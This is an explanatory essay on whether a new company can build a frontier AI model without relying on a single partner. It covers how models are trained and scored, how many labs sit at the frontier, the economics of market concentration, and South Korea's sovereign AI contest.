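# Can a new company build a frontier AI model without depending on one partner?

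## What a frontier model is and which companies build one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the best available at a given date. Familiar examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can write software, work through mathematics, read documents and images, and work on a single task for hours. A frontier lab is an organisation that trains such models itself. The three companies near the top of most public rankings in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most other firms that sell AI products rent a model from one of these three or run one that another developer has made free to download.

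This may mean that only a few labs matter and that everyone else will have to pick a supplier. That conclusion assumes that one can tell which labs are at the frontier, which is harder than it looks from the rankings. It also depends on what exactly a customer gets from a lab.

### How a lab makes a model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens (a common word, or a fragment of a rarer one), and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A small model has billions of them, and some of the largest have a trillion or more.

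In the first stage, pretraining, the lab runs an enormous body of text through the model. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns a great deal of grammar, chemistry and programming, because all of it helps with prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls this training a "compressor" and regards most of the field's other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence it produces.

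The result is a base model, which reliably does nothing more than continue text. Given a question, it may answer or may produce more questions in the same style. Post-training makes the model usable. The lab first trains it on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning). The lab then gives it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises or code with tests, and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This second step, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, produced the "reasoning" models that write out long working before they reply.

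A harness is ordinary software that gives the finished model files, tools and a command line and runs it in a loop until the task is done. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains that pretraining equips the model with knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. A company can build a harness and do much of the post-training without ever having pretrained a model. Much of the argument about who is "building AI" is about which of these jobs a company does itself.

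### What the customer gets

Most customers reach a frontier model through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends text to the developer's servers, which send text back, and the developer bills by the token. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output for its top public model, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests and compares models. The customer never holds the weights, and the developer can raise the price, retire the model or decide who gets it first. Large cloud companies also host some labs' models in their own data centres and sell access alongside storage and databases. The cloud company then bills the customer, who still has no copy of the model.

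The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them, or pay a hosting company to do so. Hosting is a large business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, was handling more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March.

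Open weights alone do not make a model open source, though. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. A company that downloads such a model can adjust it and run it indefinitely without the developer's servers, but it cannot rebuild it. To get a better base model later, the company must wait for someone to publish one or learn to train its own.

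### Log-perplexity

Because every base model learns the same task, predicting the next token, there is a natural way to score one: see how well it predicts text that it did not meet in training. Log-perplexity is the average error on that task. For a text of *N* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × [ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ],

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

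Raschka explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". In this example, a model is scored on the last two words only. If it gives "like" a probability of 0.5 after "I really", and "chocolate" a probability of 0.25 after "I really like", its errors are −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 and −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39. Its score is their average, 1.04. A better model might give the same two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which produce errors of 0.51 and 0.92 and a score of 0.71. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero. Raising *e* to the power of minus the score gives the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token.

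Labs have usually kept these numbers private. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its own to support a proposal that developers agree on common capability limits. Pachocki conceded that publishing them gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, sets out the main values. The third column below converts them using the formula just given.

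| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki says came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation; the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Newest models | below 0.8 | 45% or more | large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| One more recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | solutions to long-open mathematics problems |

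The steps look tiny compared with the capabilities that came with them. Pachocki expects further capabilities that will change the field to appear somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he does not know which capabilities they will be.

The score did not improve steadily between these points. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's score hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. From GPT-5.3 onward the score fell steeply. If that reading is right, a rival trying to match OpenAI's pretraining had a nearly fixed target in 2024 but has a moving one now. The chart doesn't show how much computation went into each model. Raschka would like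 to see the scores plotted against it, which would also help anyone trying to work out what it takes to catch up.

We cannot yet identify the frontier labs just by comparing their models' log-perplexity.

OpenAI's test text is its own internal source code, so other labs cannot run their models on it. Scores on other text are not directly comparable, because code is repetitive and easier to predict than a novel, for example. The test text is also short, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement.

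The score also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The first model above had an average error of 1.04 over two tokens. Suppose a different tokenizer splits "chocolate" into "choco" and "late", and the model gives "choco" a probability of 0.25 and "late" a probability of almost 1. The errors are now 0.69, 1.39 and 0, which average 0.69 over three tokens. The score has improved by a third, although the model is no better at predicting the text. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed tokenizers after GPT-4 and that the published curve may not correct for this.

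Both problems can be fixed. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov computed a log-perplexity that does not depend on the tokenizer for 19 open-weight models, using text from after all of them were trained. Whether the text was code, web pages or a mixture made little difference to the main result. But log-perplexity misses much of the improvement in these models. Among models with equal log-perplexity, newer ones scored higher on a broad index of capability, by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year. So about half of the improvement (52%, with a confidence interval from 35% to 75%) would have happened without better prediction, presumably through post-training. Ivanov is unsure how far this applies to the closed labs. Still, the measure would underrate a lab with a middling base model and excellent post-training, and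 for now the published values are mainly useful for comparing OpenAI's models with its earlier ones.

### Counting the frontier labs

The remaining measure is how finished models perform on tests. The best-known composite is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, which combines nine evaluations and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second, about three points lower (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), and Google's Gemini 4 Neon followed with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The three models are within four points of each other, so it seems fairly clear that these companies build frontier models.

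The answer was different three weeks earlier. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of the index on 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google's best model was eight points behind the leader. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google took first place the next day with a model that only selected users could try. Under a cutoff of five points behind the leader, that change would have raised the number of frontier labs from two to three.

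Which company leads depends on the test as much as on the date. At the October launch, models from five developers each led at least one of the nine evaluations. Besides the usual three, Meta led at answering questions about complicated PDF files, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led on a set of command-line tasks. The order of the two leading labs also depends on the subject. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that OpenAI's model at the time was ahead in mathematics and Anthropic's was ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164 on Epoch's scale.

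Fewer companies lead on harder tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis built a benchmark called GDPx from 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and the best model at launch scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. Google's best model comes fifth with 10.9%. Its actual gap may be larger, because safety filters stop the two leaders from attempting some of the biology and cybersecurity tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the same two models lead Epoch's own index. On this evidence, two labs are at the frontier and Google is close behind, though a month earlier *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) judged Google closer to the frontier than at any time since February.

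The list of frontier companies changes again when price is considered. A modern model's score depends on how much computation the buyer pays for when using it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Intelligence Index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. According to Artificial Analysis, in mid-November all the models that no other model beat on both score and cost came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The list again has three companies, with Meta in place of Google.

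The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, applies this idea most systematically and counts the most frontier developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data to April 2026, defines the "AI Economic Frontier" as the best performance available at each price. The number of developers with a model on that frontier rose from two to eight in three years, while the number developing any language model rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Both newcomers and incumbents tend to stay on the frontier for only a few months.

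This is good evidence that buyers have more choice than they used to, but much weaker evidence that there are eight frontier labs. A developer reaches the OECD's line by having the cheapest model at some level of quality, even a modest one. In November, for example, Meta's Muse Ember was the cheapest model with a score of 36 on the Intelligence Index, where the leader had 65. A model like that can be an excellent product and put real pressure on prices without bringing its maker any closer to the top. The OECD does not treat its own count as a sign of an open market either, and in the same brief it calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that so few sellers dominate it that each must reckon with what the others do.

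These counts leave out the labs' models that outsiders can't test. OpenAI's log-perplexity chart, for example, ends with an internal model that scores better than GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders can't tell how it compares with whatever Anthropic or Google has in training. A lab that holds its best models back for longer will look weaker than it is. The public rankings could therefore put the top labs in the wrong order, and they could also understate how far ahead those labs are.

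Three is probably the most defensible count of frontier companies for late 2026, if "at or near the best" means within a few points on a broad index. Someone who cares only about the hardest professional work has reason to count two. The count reaches eight only if the criterion is value for money.

### The leader in December 2026, and the gap behind it

A gap in points is hard to interpret, so Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, expresses it in time. He uses a second Artificial Analysis scale, designed for comparing models across years. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score.

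On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo with 323, which put it 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

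The older releases in Raschka's comparison suggest that followers have kept pace with the leaders but have not caught up. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew widespread attention in January 2025, was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3, released earlier in 2026, was 95 days behind.

Three months is also at the low end of the estimates. Mozilla put the lag at a little over four months in September 2026, based on the length of task that models can complete. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as closed models had half a year earlier.

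The measured gap between closed and open-weight models also depends on the tests used. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced several evaluations in its index, and the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12, although the models had not changed. The new version relies much more on questions that are not public, and it added scientific research tasks on which the open-weight models did badly. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% on these tasks, compared with 63% for the leader, and the best model whose weights were available at the time scored 13%. Developers of open-weight models may have tuned them to the older, public tests, or the models may simply be weaker at long and unfamiliar work. In either case, an estimate of a three-month gap applies only to a particular set of tests.

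A lag of a few months may hardly matter to a company that wants to buy AI. Cloutier and colleagues argue that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can already do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. But a company that wants to build a frontier model has to close that lag while the leaders keep improving, and this has been the whole difficulty. Moonshot's record shows that a lab outside the leading three can get close. The first question is whether other labs can reach the frontier and stay there. The second is whether they can do so without depending on any one supplier of models, computing power or capital that they could not replace.

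## Why the market might hold only a few labs

The usual case for doubting that more labs can reach the frontier and stay there is economic:

1. Training a frontier model requires a very large sunk cost, meaning money that the developer cannot recover if the model fails.
2. Few organisations can pay that much.
3. A model behind the frontier earns little, so an entrant cannot start small and grow on its own revenue.
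4. The leaders' advantages compound, so a latecomer falls further behind over time.
5. Therefore, only a few labs matter.

Each premise needs its own support. For example, a cost of several billion dollars would keep out a university but not an oil company, and a lab could fail to earn money from a model that millions of people use.

### Two opposite claims from 2023

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the best-known version of the argument at an Economic Times event in India in June 2023. A former Google vice-president asked him how a small Indian team with about $10 million might build something substantial. Altman replied, "It's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models" (Mathew, 2025, *'Not possible to build AI with $10 mn'*). A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many uses. Altman added that they should try anyway,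 according to Zee News.

Altman was talking about a team with $10 million, so his remark has little bearing on a company with $10 billion. In February 2025 he said people had taken it out of context. The Indian business site Storyboard18 reports that he still considered it expensive to stay at the frontier of pretrained models, but now thought small reasoning models were "doable".

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. They expected intense competition among less capable models.

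They were partly answering a leaked Google memo that reached the opposite conclusion. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo on the SemiAnalysis site in May 2023 as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that they disagreed with it. Daniel (2023) names the memo's author as Luke Sernau in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*, and explains that a moat, in Buffett's sense, is a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors.

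Sernau's evidence came from the weeks after someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, when outsiders adapted it using a technique called low-rank adaptation. One table of weights in such a model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or almost 17 million numbers. Instead of training all of them, the technique trains two thin tables, perhaps 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. The two tables contain about 65,000 numbers in total. An update typically cost around $100, and one group of universities spent $300 on a chatbot that it rated close to Google's own. Sernau called the rating method suspect, but he concluded that free models would overtake both Google and OpenAI.

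Nearly all of these projects started from a model that Meta had pretrained at its own expense. They showed that some post-training was cheap, but someone still had to pay for the base model. Sernau thought the cost of the base model would matter less over time, because cheap updates would accumulate faster than a large lab could retrain from scratch. For a while OpenAI's progress did come mostly from post-training, if Mowshowitz's reading of its log-perplexity chart is right. The steep improvement in pretraining since GPT-5.3 makes Sernau's forecast look much weaker.

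### How many firms a market can hold

The Cournot model, a standard model of competition, shows how a fixed cost limits the number of firms. Suppose *n* firms sell identical products and serving another customer costs nothing. The price is 1 − *X*/*S*, where *X* is the total quantity sold and *S* is the size of the market.

Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given. If a firm sells *x*, selling slightly more brings in the current price, 1 − *X*/*S*, but also lowers the price of everything it already sells, which costs it *x*/*S*. It stops expanding when the gain equals the loss:

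1 − *X*/*S* = *x*/*S*.

With *n* equal firms, *X* = *nx*, so each firm sells *S*/(*n* + 1) at a price of 1/(*n* + 1) and earns *S*/(*n* + 1)². Firms keep entering while those earnings cover the fixed cost *F*, so the market holds at most √(*S*/*F*) − 1 firms, rounded down.

| Market size *S* | Fixed cost *F* | Number of firms | Price | Earnings per firm before paying *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 25 | 7 | 0.125 | 25 |
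| 1,600 | 100 | 3 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 6,400 | 100 | 7 | 0.125 | 100 |

In the first row, an eighth firm would cut each firm's earnings to 1,600/81, or just under 20, which is less than the fixed cost of 25. Quadrupling the fixed cost reduces the number of firms from seven to three. If the market also quadruples, it can support seven firms again.

So expensive training leads to few labs only if its cost is large relative to the market. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) also describes how rising costs reduce the number of labs that a market of a given size can support, while better models make the market bigger. Korinek and Vipra could not say whether costs or the market would grow faster.

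A rough comparison suggests that computing costs and revenue have grown at fairly similar rates. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier systems had roughly tripled each year. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, cite figures implying that revenue tripled each year at OpenAI and grew about four and a half times a year at Anthropic. If both trends held, the number of labs the market could support would stay constant or grow slowly. But the estimates cover different periods, and higher revenue does not necessarily mean higher profit.

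A frontier lab also has to keep paying *F*, which the simple model assumes a firm pays only once. Zhang and colleagues tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from almost every major developer. The median frontier model lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and had about 4% of that share left a year later. They calculate that, with a 60% profit margin and the revenue growth that large developers have seen, a model's annualized sales must reach 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost by its fourth week for it to pay for itself. An entrant that reaches the frontier a few months late has already missed much of the period in which such a model makes money.

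### Why a bigger market may not help

In the table, a larger market has room for more firms if the fixed cost stays the same. The economist John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), studied industries in which it doesn't. He called sunk costs exogenous if technology determines them, as with the price of the smallest efficient factory, and endogenous if firms choose them. Advertising and research are endogenous because a firm can always spend more on them to make its product more attractive.

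A bigger market increases the reward for having the best product. A firm in a crowded market can then outspend its rivals and take many of their customers, so the rivals have to match the spending or leave. If this escalation keeps the fixed cost of competing at 1/64 of the size of the market, the formula gives seven firms however large the market becomes. In a market of 160,000, for example, the fixed cost is 2,500 and there is room for seven firms. If the cost had stayed at 25, there would be room for 79.

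Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, tested the theory on data from many markets and found support for most of it. Where sunk costs were endogenous, the lowest observed levels of concentration were higher, and they fell more slowly as markets grew. But the theory predicts only a minimum level of concentration, and *The Biotechnology Sector*, which applies Sutton's approach to genetically modified crops, warns against inferring a simple correlation between research spending and concentration. The theory can explain why a market won't have fifty frontier labs, but it can't predict whether there will be three or eight.

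Escalation is profitable only if many buyers will switch to a better product. Zhang and colleagues' estimates suggest that this is true of some uses of AI and not others. Across the marketplace, a one-standard-deviation improvement in capability multiplied a model's share of usage by about 15, with price and several other characteristics held constant. Estimated separately by use, the factor was about 21 for programming but only 1.7 for trivia, and the trivia estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Sutton's account therefore seems to fit AI for programming quite well, but a lab selling a trivia application has much less reason to join a spending race.

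### Why a lead might grow

Korinek and Vipra describe several ways the leading labs could extend their lead. The most familiar is economies of scale. Pretraining is expensive but answering another query costs little, so a lab's average cost falls as it gains customers. Labs also benefit from economies of scope, because adapting one model to law, medicine and programming costs much less than training a separate model for each.

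Digital platforms such as social networks had similar cost structures, and many of those markets eventually "tipped" to one or two firms after years of losses. Korinek and Vipra consider whether the other causes of tipping apply to AI:

- Network effects look weak, since one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT.
- Data from users can help a lab improve its models, but it is not the main source of quality gains. If additional data quickly becomes less useful, the process can even favour a lagging firm.
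- User inertia is a more serious problem for entrants, because people who are used to one assistant may not try another.

Another proposed cause of concentration, which platforms did not have, is the intelligence feedback loop. A lab with better internal models can use them to program and do research, and so finish its next model sooner than its rivals. As long as progress does not get harder too quickly, its lead grows. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help and no competitor can catch up. This is the strongest reason to expect advantages to compound, and the hardest to test from outside, since a lab can use its best model internally for months before selling it.

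Vertical integration, in which one company operates at several stages of production, could also protect a leader. Google has integrated upstream, towards its suppliers, by designing its own chips and training on data from YouTube. Google and Microsoft have both integrated downstream, towards their customers, by adding AI to their office software. A company that controls computing power or a popular product can shut out a rival lab that needs it. Integration can also be efficient, because it removes a layer of profit margins and reduces the risk that a supplier will exploit a customer with no alternative.

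Korinek and Vipra's assessment became more cautious between their two papers. In September 2023, one model, GPT-4, had a clear lead. By November 2024, sixteen labs had models ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard based on users' votes. OpenAI's best model at the time would have beaten the fourth-ranked lab's in only about 58% of comparisons.

### How long leads have lasted

AI models and their developers no longer stay in the lead for long. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines data from OpenRouter with records of how firms use models on Microsoft's cloud. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each remained the most capable model for about a year, but from April 2024 the most capable model changed much more often. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of usage, and none of them had been on sale that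 February. Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each had the largest share of usage at some point that year. A shorter article of the same name (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026) also describes frequent turnover among models and developers.

This is good evidence that having the best model does not keep customers for long. It is weaker evidence that new labs can displace established ones, because a lab's new model often replaces its own older one. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly took usage from earlier versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, but that share had fallen by three quarters four weeks after its successor came out. Sonnet was unusual, since Zhang and colleagues attribute about four fifths of a typical frontier model's loss to newer models from other developers. However, many of those developers were also established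 labs.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how long a developer, rather than a single model, keeps its advantage. After a release puts a developer ahead of the other leading labs, its lead shrinks by roughly 40% to 50% a year. At that rate, the lead halves in 12 to 17 months, compared with about 12 weeks for a model's share of revenue. On this evidence, leads have shrunk rather than grown, but slowly enough for a leading lab to carry some of its advantage into its next model.

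OpenRouter's data probably overstate how readily customers switch models, because its users can switch by editing one short piece of text and the data leave out people who use ChatGPT directly. In the Microsoft data, more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of those that used several sent over 90% of their usage to one. Sales data also can't rule out the intelligence feedback loop, because they don't include models that a lab keeps for itself.

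### Who buys models behind the frontier

Most usage does not involve the best model available. Demirer and colleagues found that in December 2025 the top model scored above 0.7 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, while nine tenths of measured usage went to models scoring about 0.6 or less. The models people used for programming averaged 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translation. Many paying customers evidently don't think the best model is worth its price.

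Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score. Their share of usage on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell to 25% by December as programmers adopted a new closed model from xAI. Open models can gain share without the leading labs losing business. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that the market was growing so fast that use of closed models rose even as open models gained share.

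Usage is a poor guide to income, however. If open models handle 25% of the tokens at a tenth of the price of other models, they bring in only about 3% of the money (0.025 out of a total of 0.775). Hosting companies collect much of that money, and more than twenty of them compete to serve some popular models. Zhang and colleagues found that in a typical week the ten best-selling models of any kind accounted for 88% of revenue.

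How quickly a frontier model loses share depends on what it is used for. In programming, which accounts for half of the classified usage on OpenRouter, its share halves in nine weeks. In role-play, halving takes about seven months. In translation, the share does not decline during the first year, but translation is less than 1% of usage. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter data, similarly finds that closed models do the valuable work while open models handle large volumes of low-value tasks. The economic model in *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, also predicts that customers with low-value tasks will switch to the cheap open model while those with high-value tasks stay with the premium one.

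The premise that a model behind the frontier earns little therefore seems roughly right, although a slightly older model can still attract plenty of users. An entrant will struggle to pay for a frontier model with what those users spend, so it needs money from somewhere else. Meta, for instance, could give its Llama models away because it makes its money from advertising, while a start-up must find investors who are willing to wait.

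### Few firms, weak competition and no entry

People who say only a few labs matter may mean that few companies build frontier models, that those companies face little competition, or that nobody new can join them. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

The best-supported claim is that there are few firms. Two or three companies lead the broad rankings, and fixed costs and Sutton's escalation could keep that number small even as the market grows.

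Fierce competition can keep the number of firms down, so a market with few firms is not necessarily one with weak competition. Polo (2016), in *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria*, shows that the number of firms a market can sustain depends partly on how toughly they compete on price. The market in the table's first row has a size of 1,600 and a fixed cost of 25. If the firms colluded and shared a monopolist's earnings of 400, there would be room for sixteen. Under the ordinary model, there is room for seven. If firms with identical products undercut each other until the price fell to the cost of serving a customer, none could recover its fixed cost, so there would be room for only one. Having few firms is not necessarily bad for society, because every additional firm pays the fixed cost again. In this example, total benefits minus costs are highest with three firms, although customers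 then pay twice the price they would with seven.

Judging by prices, competition among AI developers has been strong. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of GPT-4-level capability fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Developers lower prices mostly by releasing better models. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 70% a year, while the list prices of existing models hardly moved. Open models probably add to the pressure on prices even when customers don't switch to them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek's prices have anchored those of other Chinese developers since early 2025, because those developers' customers could always switch to DeepSeek.

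The leading labs can charge ten times as much as an open model with the same score, so they still have some power over prices, but how much is uncertain. *State of AI* finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. However, it compares different models, and expensive models may have advantages that the data do not capture. If customers responded so little to price, labs could raise their revenue by charging more. When Demirer and colleagues compared prices for the same model at different hosts, they found that a 10% lower price went with slightly more than 10% more usage.

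The evidence on whether new companies can enter the market is mixed. The number of developers on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 in 2025, but almost all of the newcomers released open models. The number selling closed models remained at ten from April to December. Korinek and Vipra's best example of successful entry is xAI, whose Grok-2 reached the top three within 17 months of the company's founding in March 2023. They take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can compete at the frontier.

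In economics, a contestable market is one that a newcomer can enter and leave without losing its investment. Even a single seller in such a market has to keep its price low, because a high price would immediately attract a competitor. Frontier AI is not contestable in that sense, because a company that leaves cannot recover most of what it spent. xAI's rise shows only that a very well-funded company could reach the top in 2024. Two years later, xAI is no longer among the three companies near the top of most rankings.

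## What it means to build a model independently

A company can train a model itself and still need another company's chips, data centres or money. Developers and governments describe such models as "in-house", "sovereign" or built "from scratch", but each label covers only some of the inputs. It is more useful to consider, for each input, what the developer would lose if the supplier stopped providing it.

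### The inputs

| Input | Example | If the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Another developer's base model, or a component of one | The developer keeps any copy it holds but gets no successor |
| Outputs of another model | Answers from a stronger model, used as training examples (distillation) | It keeps the examples it has but can't collect more |
| Licensed methods | Training techniques or code under contract | Its staff keep what they learned, but the right to use it may end |
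| Computing power | Time in another company's data centre | Training stops when the contract does |
| Chips | Processors bought from their designer | Existing chips keep running, but the developer can't expand |
| Capital | Investment or loans | It keeps the money it has and must fund the next model some other way |
| Routes to customers | A cloud company's catalogue, or an office program | Sales fall, and later the budget for training |

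One partner can supply several of these. Microsoft, for example, has long licensed OpenAI's technology while selling OpenAI computing power, so each has depended on the other.

A lab can keep using the weights or chips it already has if their supplier withdraws, but a supplier of computing power has to deliver it every day. A lab that loses its only data centre can't train anything the next morning, while losing its source of base models might not affect it for a year.

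### The withdrawal test

Suppose a supplier stops serving one developer but continues to serve everyone else. Could the developer replace what the supplier provided? How long would that take, and how much worse would its next model be?

Even a perfect replacement for a partner can come too late to preserve a lab's lead. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model trails the best closed one by about three months, so a leading lab that made no progress for that long would end up roughly level with a model anyone can download.

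Having several suppliers helps only if they can stand in for each other. If a lab splits its training equally among three fully booked data centres and one of them leaves, the lab loses a third of its capacity because the other two have no room for the extra work.

The suppliers also need to be unlikely to withdraw together. Suppose any one of three suppliers could meet all of a developer's needs, and each has a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year. If the withdrawals are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If half of each supplier's 10% instead comes from a single event that would remove all three, such as an export ban, the chance rises to just over 5%, about fifty times as high.

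### South Korea's rule on borrowed weights

South Korea's government runs a contest to produce a national AI model, with a target of 95% of the performance of leading global models. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reports that the science ministry asked developers to do everything from design to pretraining themselves. A fine-tuned version of a foreign model would not qualify, however well it performed.

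The ministry announced the results of the first round on 15 January 2026. Teams could earn up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessments and 25 for user assessments. According to The Asia Business Daily, NC AI was the only one of the five teams that would have been eliminated on points alone. The ministry also eliminated Naver Cloud, which belongs to the country's largest search company, for breaking the rule on independence.

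Naver's model could take in images as well as text through an encoder, a component that turns images, video or sound into numbers that a language model can process. Naver took the encoder's weights from Qwen, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and left them unchanged while it trained the rest of the model.

Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) includes a transcript of the ministry's briefing. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said a team had to initialise its model's weights (set them to starting values) and then train them itself. He accepted that developers often use outside encoders, but objected that Naver had kept its borrowed encoder frozen. Naver replied that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed one was a small part of the model, but the ministry had already finished its evaluation. Experts had also criticised how two other teams,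 Upstage and SK Telecom, credited earlier work, but they treated this as an ethical lapse rather than a technical failure because both teams had trained their own weights.

The withdrawal test leads to a different conclusion about Naver. Alibaba could not have recalled the encoder, and if Naver's account is right, Naver could have replaced it with its own. Without Alibaba, Naver would probably have had to do more work and perhaps accept lower accuracy.

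The ministry still had a reason for its rule. Ryu wanted to stop teams from "free-riding on someone else's training experience", and using a frozen component doesn't show that a team could make a better one next year. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that what matters is the legal right and practical ability to modify and run a model, whoever trained it first. That test seems right for a model already in use, but it doesn't show whether the model's owner could build the next one. The ministry moved partly away from a simple pass or fail, promising to score later entries by how much of the training each team had done.

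The rule also did not cover computing power, which the state supplied. Ahn (안, 2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, reports that each of the three teams remaining after the second round was to receive about 1,000 GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. Renting them for six months would cost about 40 billion won per team, or roughly $30 million. LG and SK Telecom could presumably find that money elsewhere, but a start-up would have more difficulty.

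One start-up, Motif Technologies, has already lost this support despite outscoring three competitors on a benchmark. It joined for the second round, and its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG, according to Lee (2026) in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The ministry eliminated Motif in August, citing lower marks for usability, and offered it no special help afterwards.

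The Korean government now plans a larger programme with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that 3.9 trillion won of this would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs. About 83% of the public money for a national model would therefore go on one American company's chips. If Nvidia refused to deliver them, the programme would have to find other chips or wait. Once Nvidia's chips were running in Korea, a refusal to supply more would affect only the next expansion.

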